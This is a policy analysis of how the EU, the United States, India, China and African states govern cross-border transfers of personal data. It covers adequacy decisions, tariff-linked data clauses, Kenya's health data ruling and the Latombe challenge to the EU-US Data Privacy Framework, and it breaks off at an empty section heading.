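Kenya wants an EU adequacy decision so that European companies will send it more work. Indonesia agreed to treat the United States as a safe destination for personal data in a deal that lowered US tariffs on Indonesian goods. Many governments would like to satisfy both powers, because a dispute with either is expensive. A country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but each European customer must first sign contractual clauses and assess local law, and may prefer a supplier elsewhere. A country that resists US demands on data may face tariffs on exports such as shoes or palm oil.

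Brussels examines another country's law and decides whether Europeans' data may go there. In its recent trade agreements, Washington gets the other country to declare American protection adequate. A government can agree to both, but EU law also covers later transfers of the data to other countries, so the two commitments can conflict.

### How a country becomes adequate

No country has a right to an adequacy assessment. In 2017, the Commission said it would choose candidates based on their trade and political relationship with the EU, the volume of data flows, and their value as a model for their region. The choice is therefore partly political, even though candidates must then meet the legal test of essential equivalence.

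Officials compare the candidate country's laws, regulator, courts and surveillance powers with EU standards, and often ask for changes. The Commission doesn't have to follow the European Data Protection Board's opinion on the draft decision, but member states can block the draft by a qualified majority. The European Parliament has no vote, but according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Parliament or the Council can ask the Commission at any time to maintain, amend or withdraw a decision that exceeds the Commission's powers. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the process for being long and lacking transparency.

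Sixteen countries and territories had an EU adequacy decision in late 2026, according to the law firm Conesa Legal. The European Patent Organisation, an intergovernmental body, also has one.

| Year | Recognised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | Andorra, Argentina, Canada, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | In Canada, only commercial organisations |
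| 2019 | Japan | Businesses covered by its privacy law |
| 2021 | South Korea, United Kingdom | The British decision has an end date |
| 2023 | United States | Only companies in the Data Privacy Framework |
| 2025 | European Patent Organisation | |
| 2026 | Brazil | |

The Commission adopted the first 11 adequacy decisions under the law that preceded the GDPR, and it upheld all of them in a review published in January 2024. South Korea's review came in July 2026, followed in November by the EDPB's *Statement 2/2026* (2026). The United Kingdom's decision expires unless it is renewed. In June 2025, the Commission extended that decision for six months while it assessed changes to British law, and it granted a full renewal that December.

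### Brazil's mutual recognition with the EU

Brazil passed a general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018. Like the GDPR, it requires a legal ground for processing and applies to foreign companies that serve people in the country. The regulator, the ANPD, began inside the president's office, which would have been a weak point in any European assessment. In 2022, Brazil made the ANPD legally autonomous and added data protection to the fundamental rights in its constitution.

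The Commission opened the formal procedure on 5 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the board's opinion highlighted how closely Brazilian law matches the GDPR. The board also asked the Commission to look further at details including Brazil's onward transfer rules and its protection of trade secrets, which can limit what companies must tell people.

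The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026, and White & Case's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* dates the joint announcement to 27 January. Brazil recognised the EU in return through ANPD Resolution 32/2026, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. These are separate legal acts, so either side could withdraw its own without the other's consent.

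The adequacy decisions between the EU and Brazil cover data transfers for business, administrative and research purposes. A hospital in Lisbon can now send chest X-rays to a company in São Paulo that is training a diagnostic model, on the same terms as to one in Porto. The hospital still needs a legal ground and an exception for health data, but it no longer needs contractual clauses. The Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire expects lower costs and less legal risk for companies on both sides (*Adequacy Decisions between the European Union and Brazil*, 2026).

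Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes the adequacy decision as part of the EU's wider trade partnership with Brazil and other Latin American countries. The political link is plausible, since the EU signed its trade agreement with Brazil and three neighbours the same month. But the decision is legally separate, because the Commission refuses to bargain over data protection in trade talks.

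Brazil has won recognition from Brussels but has also drawn American complaints. In July 2025, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including the country's limits on sending personal data to the United States.

### Kenya's application

In May 2024, Ondrej Šimek, the EU's deputy ambassador, announced in Nairobi that Kenya and the EU had begun Africa's first adequacy talks. Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act largely mirrors the GDPR, according to *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement* in Privacy Laws & Business. Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's data commissioner, told the publication that the two sides were looking for remaining gaps and that an independent regulator was important to the outcome.

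Kassait's office, the ODPC, expects "immense economic benefits" from an EU adequacy decision (*Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision*, 2024). Its later report, *Data without Borders* (2026), argues that strong data protection not only attracts trade and investment but also lets businesses inside Kenya compete on equal terms.

Outsourcing is one likely beneficiary, according to CADE Project's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments*. Kenyan workers already label training data for foreign AI companies. With an adequacy decision, a European developer could send user conversations to Nairobi for grading without arranging extra safeguards for each transfer. But adequacy protects only the people whose conversations the graders read. Kenyan data workers have complained for years of low pay and of psychological harm from violent material,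 and more European business wouldn't by itself solve either problem.

Kenya did not yet have its decision in November 2026, when *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) announced progress towards mutual recognition. Michael McGrath is the EU commissioner responsible for data protection.

### What Indonesia promised Washington

Indonesia signed its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 19 February 2026. The agreement set a 19% American tariff on Indonesian goods, below the threatened 32% (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

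The data clause in Indonesia's deal with America is one sentence in an annex, which the World Trade Institute (WTI) publishes in its treaty database. Indonesia must treat America as a "jurisdiction that provides adequate data protection", so that companies can be sure Indonesian law allows them to send personal data there. The clause covers the whole country, not just certified companies, and sets no conditions on American surveillance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued when the two governments announced the deal, says American companies had sought such reforms for years.

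Indonesia's 2022 data protection law lets companies send data to countries whose protection at least equals Indonesia's. To send data elsewhere, they need binding safeguards or, failing that, consent. The treaty settles in advance whether American law meets the standard, though an assessment might have reached the same answer.

The main text of the US-Indonesia agreement, in WTI's *Indonesia* (2026), also limits Indonesia's dealings with other trading partners. Indonesia must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Indonesia signs a new free trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests and talks fail, the United States may end its own agreement with Indonesia and restore the earlier tariff. China is the obvious target, though the wording could cover an agreement with the EU. The threat is somewhat weaker now, because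 the US Supreme Court ruled the day after the signing that the emergency law used to impose the earlier tariff didn't authorise it. Washington can still impose tariffs under other laws.

Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, defended the clause to the state news agency ANTARA. She said that Indonesians' data had long flowed to American platforms, and that the agreement gives those flows a clearer legal basis while the data protection law stays in force. Her description of everyday life online is fair, but it doesn't show whether American protection is adequate.

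Critics quoted in The Jakarta Post see a possible breach of both that law and the constitution. The Center of Reform on Economics, a research group in Jakarta, called the wider agreement a new form of economic exploitation. Rianto is more conciliatory. In *Between Trade and Trust*, a policy brief for a regional research institute, he proposes that Indonesia eventually seek a reciprocal and enforceable privacy framework with the United States. Indonesia made its promise before its own system was complete, and only recently issued the regulation that implements its law. An article in Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report December 2026* (2026) covers that regulation.

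### What Argentina promised, and to whom

Argentina has more to lose, because it has held an EU adequacy decision since 2003. Its agreement with the United States, signed in February 2026, contains a similar clause. *What Does the Argentina–US Agreement Entail for IT Matters?*, by the Argentine law firm Marval, summarises the clause as a duty to provide certainty about transfers, "including by recognizing the United States" as adequate under the criteria of Argentina's data protection agency. The reference to these criteria leaves the agency more discretion than Indonesia's clause allows.

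The agreement isn't yet in force. The two governments amended it in October after the American tariff ruling, according to iProfesional's *Argentina y EE.UU. modificaron el acuerdo comercial y buscan destrabar su aprobación* (2026). President Javier Milei's government then sent it to the Senate, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno envió al Senado el acuerdo comercial con Estados Unidos* (2026) reported on 2 December. Congress can approve or reject it, but can't change its terms without a new negotiation.

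Suppose a travel company in Madrid sends customer complaints to an analytics company in Buenos Aires. The Argentine company then wants to pass them to an AI developer in Texas that hasn't joined the Data Privacy Framework.

Argentine law generally forbids transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and Argentina's original list of adequate countries left out the United States, according to JD Supra's *Argentine Data Protection Authority Approves Model Clauses*. Without recognition, an analytics company sending complaints from Argentina to Texas needs a contract with suitable safeguards or another exception. It would need neither if Argentina recognised the United States as a whole.

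EU law applies differently depending on the analytics company's role. If it only processes the complaints for the Madrid company, the GDPR requires a contract that limits it to the Madrid company's instructions, including on transfers abroad. The Madrid company couldn't approve a transfer to Texas without a valid safeguard, such as contractual clauses. The EDPB supports using other model clauses for onward transfers, so the parties may not need the Commission's.

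The case is harder when an analytics company uses the data for its own purposes and has no European business that would make it directly subject to the GDPR. Argentine law then governs what the company does with the data, and a Spanish regulator has little power over it. But under Article 44 of the GDPR, onward transfers must not undermine Europeans' protection. If the Madrid company knew that the data was only passing through Buenos Aires on its way to Texas, a regulator could treat this as an unlawful transfer to the United States.

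The Commission must consider a country's onward transfer rules when it assesses adequacy, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. If Argentina let European data flow freely to American companies outside the framework, the Commission could demand a fix or suspend Argentina's adequacy decision. Suspension would penalise every Argentine company that receives European data for a promise the Argentine government made to Washington.

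Madrid's travellers could also lose access to the Data Protection Review Court. President Biden's 2022 order lets people complain about data sent to the United States from a country that the attorney general has designated. The EU's designation covers Spain, but Argentina has none, so the travellers' data would probably not qualify if it reached Texas from Buenos Aires.

Juan Fernando Brügge, an Argentine deputy, raised much of this in a request for information, *Proyecto de Resolucion* (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). He asked whether the data protection agency had given any opinion before the government announced its commitment, and whether officials had considered Section 702 and the two Schrems judgments. He also asked whether Argentina had sought the remedies that Europeans obtained, and whether a hasty recognition could endanger its standing with the EU. Brügge doesn't oppose closer trade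 with the United States, but he argues that a finding of adequacy should follow an assessment. Argentina hasn't updated its own data protection law for more than two decades, according to *Protección de datos* by Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group.

Argentina could avoid the conflict by recognising the United States while keeping stricter onward transfer rules for data that arrives from Europe. Europeans' data would then be better protected in Argentina than Argentines' own. Argentina could instead recognise only American companies that join a certification scheme and ask Washington for a designation, which would protect Argentines too. Washington might object that this falls short of recognising the country. Under the February text in WTI's *Argentina* (2026), a government that believes the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law, after consultations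 where practicable. The agreement has no arbitration panel and leaves the United States free to impose new tariffs. Argentina could also leave the agreement with six months' notice.

### Four countries with a foot in each system

Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom have EU adequacy decisions and also take part in Global CBPR, the American-backed certification scheme for companies. The two are compatible as long as companies cannot use a certificate to send European data onward with less protection.

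Japan has gone furthest in separating the EU and US-backed systems. To obtain an EU adequacy decision, it adopted binding extra rules that apply only to data from Europe, including a ban on relying on the older Asia-Pacific certificate. Japan promotes this combination of the two systems internationally as "data free flow with trust", a phrase Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in January 2019, the month the decision took effect.

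The United Kingdom recognises only certified American companies. Since October 2023, British organisations have been able to send data to members of the Data Privacy Framework that join its UK extension, and the US government has designated the UK as a country from which it accepts complaints. After Brexit, British ministers wanted the freedom to make such arrangements themselves. A 2025 law went further, letting them approve countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than Britain's. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned that the country could lose its EU adequacy status because of the reform. The Commission accepted the law as written when it renewed that status in December, but ministers could still approve a country that the EU considers unsafe.

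Canada has promised more to Washington. Its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico restricts governments' ability to limit data transfers and recognises the Asia-Pacific certificate as a valid transfer mechanism. Governments may still limit transfers for legitimate public policy goals, but they have to show that a restriction is no greater than necessary. When an earlier Pacific trade agreement contained a similar promise, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist warned that Canada could be trapped between a European demand for transfer limits and a treaty that forbids them.

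South Korea faced the same pressure in November 2025. In a joint statement on a deal that lowered American tariffs, it promised to facilitate transfers of personal and location data. It did not declare US data protection adequate, so its regulator kept control over the conditions for transfers.

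## Countries that set their own terms: India, China and African states

India has not promised the EU or the US that personal data may leave the country freely. China lets companies export small amounts of ordinary data but requires state approval for large or sensitive transfers. The African Union wants data to move easily among its 55 members but to leave the bloc on stricter terms. All of them object to rules written by the EU or the US, but they have little else in common. Kenya, an African Union member, is nonetheless seeking EU recognition of its data protection rules.

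### India's refusal at Osaka

Japan used its 2019 G20 presidency to promote "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely among countries that can rely on each other to protect it. At the Osaka summit that June, the leaders of 23 countries and the EU signed the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019). It contains no rules about data, but its signatories launched the "Osaka Track", a process to promote international rules on electronic commerce, including at the World Trade Organization (WTO). India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign.

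India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called data "a new form of wealth" and said that any rules must consider the needs of developing countries, according to Business Today's *G20 Summit* (2019). He wanted governments to discuss data within the WTO. The Osaka signatories already planned to negotiate there, but only among the 78 members that had joined the e-commerce talks. India was probably objecting that a subgroup would write rules that the other members would later find hard to refuse.

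Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, had given a broader reason a few weeks earlier. He told other G20 trade ministers that countries must have a sovereign right to use their data for their people's welfare, and that supporting free trade doesn't automatically justify free data flows. The Hans India's *Countries must have sovereign right to use data for welfare of people* reports that he also asked for time and "policy space", the freedom to write domestic rules before accepting international ones. According to Business Standard, India again declined to accept data free flow with trust in September 2020 because it considered the concept poorly understood and missing from many countries' laws.

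Gokhale said the other BRICS countries shared India's view about the WTO, but Brazil, Russia and China signed the Osaka Declaration. The BRICS leaders' joint statement from the same summit, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, affirms "the role of data for development" and is consistent with either signing or not signing the declaration. Palit (2019) found China's position on data flows similar to those of India, Indonesia and South Africa, but those three took a much harder line on the negotiations, which China could join without changing its law.

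India seems to have lost little by staying out of the WTO e-commerce negotiations. The United States withdrew its proposals on free data flows in October 2023, and the text negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained no general commitment to allow such flows.

### India's rules on transfers

Unlike the GDPR, India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* lets companies send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there. They need no adequacy decision or contractual clauses. Stricter rules in other laws still apply, including the central bank's 2018 order that companies store payment data only in India.

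The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also let the government restrict transfers by "significant data fiduciaries", companies it singles out because of factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data or the risk to national security. Under rule 13, the government can forbid these companies to send specified kinds of personal data abroad, along with the related traffic data, which records where the information travelled. A committee of officials must first recommend which data to keep in India.

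Rule 15 of India's data protection rules generally allows transfers of personal data abroad but lets the government set conditions on making the data available to a foreign state or its agencies. India could use this power against American laws that also worry Europeans, such as the CLOUD Act. A cloud company might then have to choose between obeying an Indian order and obeying an American warrant.

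The system's openness will therefore depend on orders that ministers can issue without returning to parliament. Exporters face less paperwork than in Europe but have less assurance that a transfer will stay legal. Most of the Act's duties and both of these rules take effect only in May 2027, a date that DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15* also gives.

The Act protects India's outsourcing industry too. If a company in Bengaluru processes foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client, it is exempt from most of the Act, including the transfer rule. It must still secure the data, but a Spaniard whose insurance claim it handles has no right under Indian law to see or correct her file.

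This exemption would make it hard for India to obtain an EU adequacy decision, because the Commission would assess how well Indian law protects data from Europe. The government's power to exempt security agencies from the whole Act and its control over appointments to the Data Protection Board, whose members serve only two years, would also be obstacles. India has so far preferred to keep these powers, and its outsourcing companies have built a very large business with European customers by using contractual clauses.

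### Which public posts an AI developer may use

The Indian Act doesn't apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The Act's example is a blogger who reveals personal data on social media. An AI developer can copy her posts without her consent, and she can't use the Act to make the developer erase them. In Europe, the developer would need a legal ground to copy the posts, and the blogger would have a right to object.

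The exemption does not cover everything that people post publicly. If the woman on the gardening forum lived in Pune, her name and town would be exempt because she posted them herself, but information about her husband's Parkinson's disease would be exempt only if he had her publish it. Otherwise, the developer would need his consent or one of the Act's "legitimate uses", a closed list that covers situations such as medical emergencies and employment. India has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest basis, so a developer that has scraped data about third parties could be worse off under Indian law than under European law.

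A crawler can't determine who had permission to post what, so developers might rely on another exemption, for research and statistics. It applies if they follow government standards and don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. A university training an experimental model would have a good case for the exemption, but a company building a commercial chatbot would have a weaker one because the Act doesn't define research.

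India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers processing inside India, and processing abroad that is connected with offering goods or services to people there. A developer that trains a model in Virginia and has no users in India would be outside the Act. If it sold subscriptions in Mumbai, the Act might apply, though the developer could argue that training the model is separate from selling it.

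### India's talks with Brussels and Washington

India and the EU finished negotiating a free trade agreement in January 2026. In *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2026), both sides recognise privacy as a fundamental right, and each stays free to decide its own level of protection, including its rules on data transfers. They postponed the question of cross-border data flows to a review after five years, according to *India–EU Free Trade Agreement*, an analysis by the Indian think tank CSEP.

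The result suits both the EU, which refuses to negotiate over data protection in trade agreements, and India, which doesn't want to give up its power to restrict transfers. India made a similar choice with Britain. The UK government's *UK India CETA chapter 12 digital trade* explains that Britain may negotiate terms on data flows and localisation once India grants them to another trading partner. India therefore has a reason to refuse such terms to every partner, since if it granted them to the United States, Britain would ask for them too.

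India's trade agreement with the EU bars either government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of market access. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, warns that the exceptions are narrow and mostly let regulators react to problems, which could leave India unable to audit algorithms in advance. If she is right, India protected its control over data better than its control over the AI systems built with that data. CSEP sees a benefit for Indian software companies, which won't have to disclose their code in Europe.

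India's talks with the United States are less settled. Data localisation was still under discussion in June 2026, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026). In November, American trade officials visited Delhi to discuss AI, intellectual property, financial services and "regulatory data protection", according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026). That term usually refers to protecting the trial results that drug companies give to regulators, so it isn't evidence of a deal on personal data.

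An Indian official told the newspaper that these meetings were separate from the formal trade negotiations, whose first phase mainly covers goods, customs, economic security and non-tariff barriers. But the United States considers the topics discussed in November to be trade barriers that India must address with or without a deal. By late November, India expected the EU agreement to start in early 2027 and was still negotiating with the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *India continues US trade talks, eyes early 2027 rollout of EU FTA* (2026). India, which has a much larger market to offer than Indonesia, has so far avoided declaring American data protection adequate.

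### How data leaves China

China began with strict localisation. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to store personal data and "important data" inside the country. Important data is information that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. The 2021 Personal Information Protection Law then set conditions for other companies that export personal data.

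An exporter may have to use one of three procedures. The first is a security assessment, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, considers the purpose of the export, the sensitivity of the data and the law of the destination country. The regulator can refuse the transfer, and an approval lasts three years. The second is a standard contract that binds the foreign recipient, somewhat like the EU's clauses, but the exporter must file it with the authorities along with a risk assessment. The third is certification of the transfer by an approved body.

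In March 2024, after complaints from foreign businesses and a fall in foreign investment, the regulator relaxed the thresholds.

| What a company exports, counted from 1 January each year | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three procedures |
| Ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | File a standard contract or obtain certification |
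| Ordinary data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Any important data | Pass a security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure generally need an assessment however many people's data they send abroad. Some transfers are exempt for everyone, including those needed to book a hotel, make a payment or manage a multinational's staff. A German carmaker can therefore send its Shanghai employees' records to Stuttgart fairly easily, but a Shanghai hospital would need the state's approval to send 12,000 patients' scans to a German AI laboratory.

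Like India, China does not apply its export rules to data that comes from abroad for processing and then leaves again, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal data or important data. Both governments want the work of processing foreign clients' records.

Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. This is a stronger barrier to a CLOUD Act order than anything in the GDPR, but it protects people only from foreign governments. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Chinese courts don't offer an independent remedy comparable to the one the EU demands of the United States.

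### China's appeal to other countries

China launched its Global Cross-Border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative in November 2024. In a speech quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Xi Jinping offered to work with other countries to make data transfers "efficient, convenient and secure". Under the initiative, governments would allow data to move for normal business and social purposes and respect differences between national systems. They could still regulate transfers to protect national security, privacy and other public interests.

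China also used the initiative to oppose restrictions that single out particular countries or companies without evidence. This was fairly clearly aimed at Washington, which was then preparing its rule against selling bulk sensitive data to China. The initiative's exceptions are broad enough for China to keep its own security assessments. A country that joined would gain no right to receive Chinese data and no independent body to settle disputes, so the initiative is closer to a diplomatic position than to a transfer system.

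China's approach appeals partly because China asks for neither a GDPR-style law nor an independent regulator, which may attract governments that couldn't pass a European assessment or wouldn't want one. The EU, by contrast, examines a partner's surveillance laws, and the US has tied data promises to tariffs. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the BRICS countries have nearly half the world's population and that some scholars expect China to bring them closer to its approach to privacy and AI. The Forum also thinks China's influence may remain mainly in the Asia-Pacific region.

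The BRICS members' other commitments support the more cautious view. Brazil has mutual recognition with the EU. Indonesia, which joined the group in January 2025, has promised to treat American data protection as adequate. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, partly because it feared they sent Indians' data to China. The group's governments adopted a joint understanding on the data economy in 2025, but it doesn't require members to accept one another's rules.

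### What the African Union wants

African leaders endorsed the African Union's Data Policy Framework in 2022. It treats data as a strategic asset and recommends that member states adopt compatible laws, set up independent regulators and share infrastructure. It aims to let data cross borders as freely as possible while countries share the benefits fairly and protect human rights and security. It does not call for general localisation. Most African markets are too small to support a full set of data centres and AI companies, so a Rwandan developer needs data and customers from elsewhere on the continent.

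The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy followed in 2024. In a passage quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, it calls for African countries to be able to "self-manage their data and AI" and to use "regulated data flows". It also calls for African datasets, language resources and computing power. Neither document binds member states. The African Union's binding treaty on data protection, the Malabo Convention, generally allows transfers outside the union only to countries with adequate protection. The convention took nine years to collect the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force in 2023, and most African states still aren't bound by it.

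Both policies respond to a common complaint that raw data leaves Africa while companies elsewhere add the value. Suppose a hospital in Kisumu gives 50,000 chest X-rays to a company in Boston, which trains a diagnostic model on them and sells the hospital a subscription. The hospital supplied scarce data but owns no part of the product. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, argues for governing data so that countries share the gains more fairly and keep enough freedom to pursue their own development goals.

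But besides the X-rays, the company needed processors, engineers and money to build the model, all of which are scarcer in Kisumu than in Boston. A ban on exporting the scans would protect the hospital from a bad deal but wouldn't give it those resources. Better terms, such as free use of the model or a share of the revenue, would address the complaint more directly.

### Kenya's health data agreement in court

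American health agreements turned this argument into a legal dispute. In December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a health cooperation framework with a related data-sharing agreement. The United States committed $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya's own commitments brought the total to about $2.5 billion. The money supports treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so Kenya was far less free to refuse than a company negotiating over advertising data.

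Kenya's High Court suspended the framework that month after activists and a senator challenged it. In October 2026, the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension while the case continued. It ruled that the danger of interrupting treatment outweighed the risks of letting the programme proceed, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It did not decide whether the agreements were lawful.

The American envoy, Carla Benini, responded to the privacy complaint in November by saying the patient data was anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). Anonymisation lowers the risk to individual patients if it works, but the United States doesn't accept the same assurance for its own citizens. Its bulk data rule covers health records even after a company has removed the names.

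On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements unconstitutional. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the ruling took effect immediately. The judge found that the government had violated Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), by the Kenyan health rights organisation KELIN Kenya, reports that she considered the framework a binding agreement rather than a treaty, but held that the executive couldn't commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation.

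The ruling is about how the government made the agreements and doesn't establish that sharing health data with the United States is unlawful, so Kenya could consult the public and sign similar terms again. The case is still a useful example for other African campaigners, because they can challenge a secretive negotiation without first proving that anyone misused a patient's record.

The attorney general and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked the judge to delay the ruling's effect for 30 days, and she refused. The commissioner's request is awkward for Kenya's application to Brussels. A regulator may have good reasons to prevent a sudden interruption in health services, but European officials assessing its independence will probably ask why it sided with the government.

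Zimbabwe's government objected to the terms of a similar offer and withdrew from talks on the proposed $367 million health agreement. It explained in February 2026 that it would have had to share biological samples and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. It wanted a better return for the state, whereas Kenya's campaigners mainly wanted to protect patients and give the public a say. A contract that guaranteed cheap vaccines could therefore satisfy Zimbabwe without giving Kenyan patients any control over their records.

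### The working group at the United Nations

Developing countries have tried to move the discussion to the United Nations, where they have a majority. In negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, the G77 group of developing countries and China pressed for fairer data rules. The compact created a working group on data governance under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The working group has 27 member states and 27 non-government members, according to IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established*.

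Its work covers four subjects: basic principles, compatibility between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe cross-border flows. Including benefit-sharing is a success for the countries that supply data, because neither an EU adequacy decision nor a Global CBPR certificate addresses it. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (2026), Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian advocacy group, argues for connecting the four subjects. In the Kisumu example, if one set of negotiators made it easier to export the X-rays while another discussed the hospital's share of the profits, the exports might start long before the payments.

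The UN CSTD working group on data governance met for the fifth time in March 2026, mainly to develop the structure and content of its report (Digital Watch, *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*). A first draft, quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, recognised that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". That is uncontroversial, and it doesn't settle who should be paid for data or when a country may keep data within its borders.

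The group's deadline for reporting to the General Assembly is the 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Its mandate, published by UNCTAD, allows it to make recommendations but not to impose rules. A recommendation on benefit-sharing would give Zimbabwe or Kenya something to cite in a negotiation but would not oblige the United States to change its terms.

### Three premises and their weak points

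Much of what these governments argue rests on three premises:

1. Data is a national resource, so the country that produces it should control it and share in the profits.
2. Rules made by the EU and the United States become the default for everyone else.
3. Countries that develop their digital industries later need policy space, so they shouldn't make permanent promises about data yet.

The comparison with a natural resource explains why a country might bargain over data, but sharing data doesn't use it up. A mine can sell a tonne of copper only once, whereas a hospital in Kisumu can share its X-rays with Boston and still use them itself. The important issue is therefore who can use the data and on what terms. The Takshashila Institution's *India’s policy on data must focus on access, not physical location* called India's refusal to join the Osaka Track prudent but criticised the country's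 presumption in favour of localisation.

Calling personal data a national resource also transfers a claim to that data from the person to the state. Localisation makes the data easy for domestic police and intelligence agencies to obtain. This seriously endangers dissidents in China, where no independent court can stop the state. India has stronger courts and a constitutional right to privacy, but its government can exempt security agencies from the data protection law altogether. Governments that object to American surveillance are more convincing if they accept limits on their own surveillance.

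Indonesia's promise to Washington and the spread of GDPR-style laws support the second premise. But many countries copied parts of the GDPR because they wanted a privacy law and a tested model was available. India's agreement with the EU shows that a large country can refuse the default and still get a trade deal. Small countries have less choice, and a regional position would help them. The African Union has written such a position, but its members keep negotiating with Washington and Brussels separately.

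Policy space is valuable only to a government that uses it. India asked for time in 2019, passed its data protection law in 2023 and will apply most of it in 2027. During those eight years, foreign companies could collect Indians' data under much weaker rules. Delay also hurts local developers, who can't plan around restrictions that ministers might announce later. A trade agreement with a review date, like India's with the EU, preserves some freedom without leaving the subject open indefinitely. A country can also pass a strong privacy law while it waits, because it can protect its own people without making commitments to anyone abroad.

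## Will the current framework survive in court?

The Data Privacy Framework (DPF) was still in force in November 2026, and an EU court had upheld it once. Judges could reject it because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises, has lost its legal protection from the president, or because American intelligence agencies may still have too much freedom to read Europeans' data. A ruling about the FTC would mostly lead companies to switch to other legal tools for transferring data, but a ruling about surveillance would weaken those tools too.

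The commercial side now has the clearer legal defect. The only case before the EU courts, however, is about surveillance.

### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued the Commission in September 2023 as an ordinary user of platforms that send his data to the United States. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Anyone who challenges a Commission decision normally has to show that it affects them directly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble not this time* (2025), the judges considered Latombe's arguments without deciding whether he met that requirement.

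| Latombe's objection | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The US executive controls the Data Protection Review Court | The attorney general must consult an oversight board before appointing judges, and can dismiss them only for cause |
| The executive created that court without a law from Congress | Guarantees of independence matter more than the type of legal text |
| Agencies collect data in bulk without independent approval beforehand | Review afterwards is enough, and the Data Protection Review Court provides it |
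| The president can secretly add purposes for bulk collection | This power doesn't conflict with European human rights case law |
| The US has no general right against fully automated decisions | The GDPR often still applies, and American sector laws cover areas such as credit, housing and jobs |
| The framework's data security rules are too weak | The wording differs from the GDPR's, but the protection is equivalent |

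The judges' answer on the review court's origins had good support in Schrems II, where the Court of Justice had accepted that a body outside the judiciary could give Europeans a remedy if its guarantees were equivalent to a court's.

The General Court's answer on bulk collection is easier to attack. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, agrees with the General Court that Schrems II never required approval in advance. But the review court acts only after someone complains, and people rarely know that an agency has copied their data from a cable, so its judges will see very little bulk collection. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that the General Court also counted inspectors general and congressional committees as safeguards.

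Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, finds the judgment less demanding than the Court of Justice's own rulings on intelligence services. The General Court relied more on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more latitude over national security. The Court of Justice may well prefer its own case law.

The General Court also assessed American law as it stood on 10 July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision, so it disregarded everything the Trump administration had done since. Nash treats this as a normal limit on an action for annulment. Allioui calls it a departure from earlier rulings, in which the Court of Justice considered later facts. The difference probably comes from the route each case took, as both Schrems cases reached the Court of Justice through an Irish court. In the first, the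 judges said they had to take later circumstances into account. A challenger who wants the judges to consider events in 2025 and 2026 should therefore start in a national court.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, which repeat the first four objections in the table. Latombe dropped the points about automated decisions and data security, so the appeal is only about government access. The Court of Justice could annul the framework or send the case back. Nash also thinks it could find that Latombe had no right to sue, which would leave the framework in force without a ruling on its substance.

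### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

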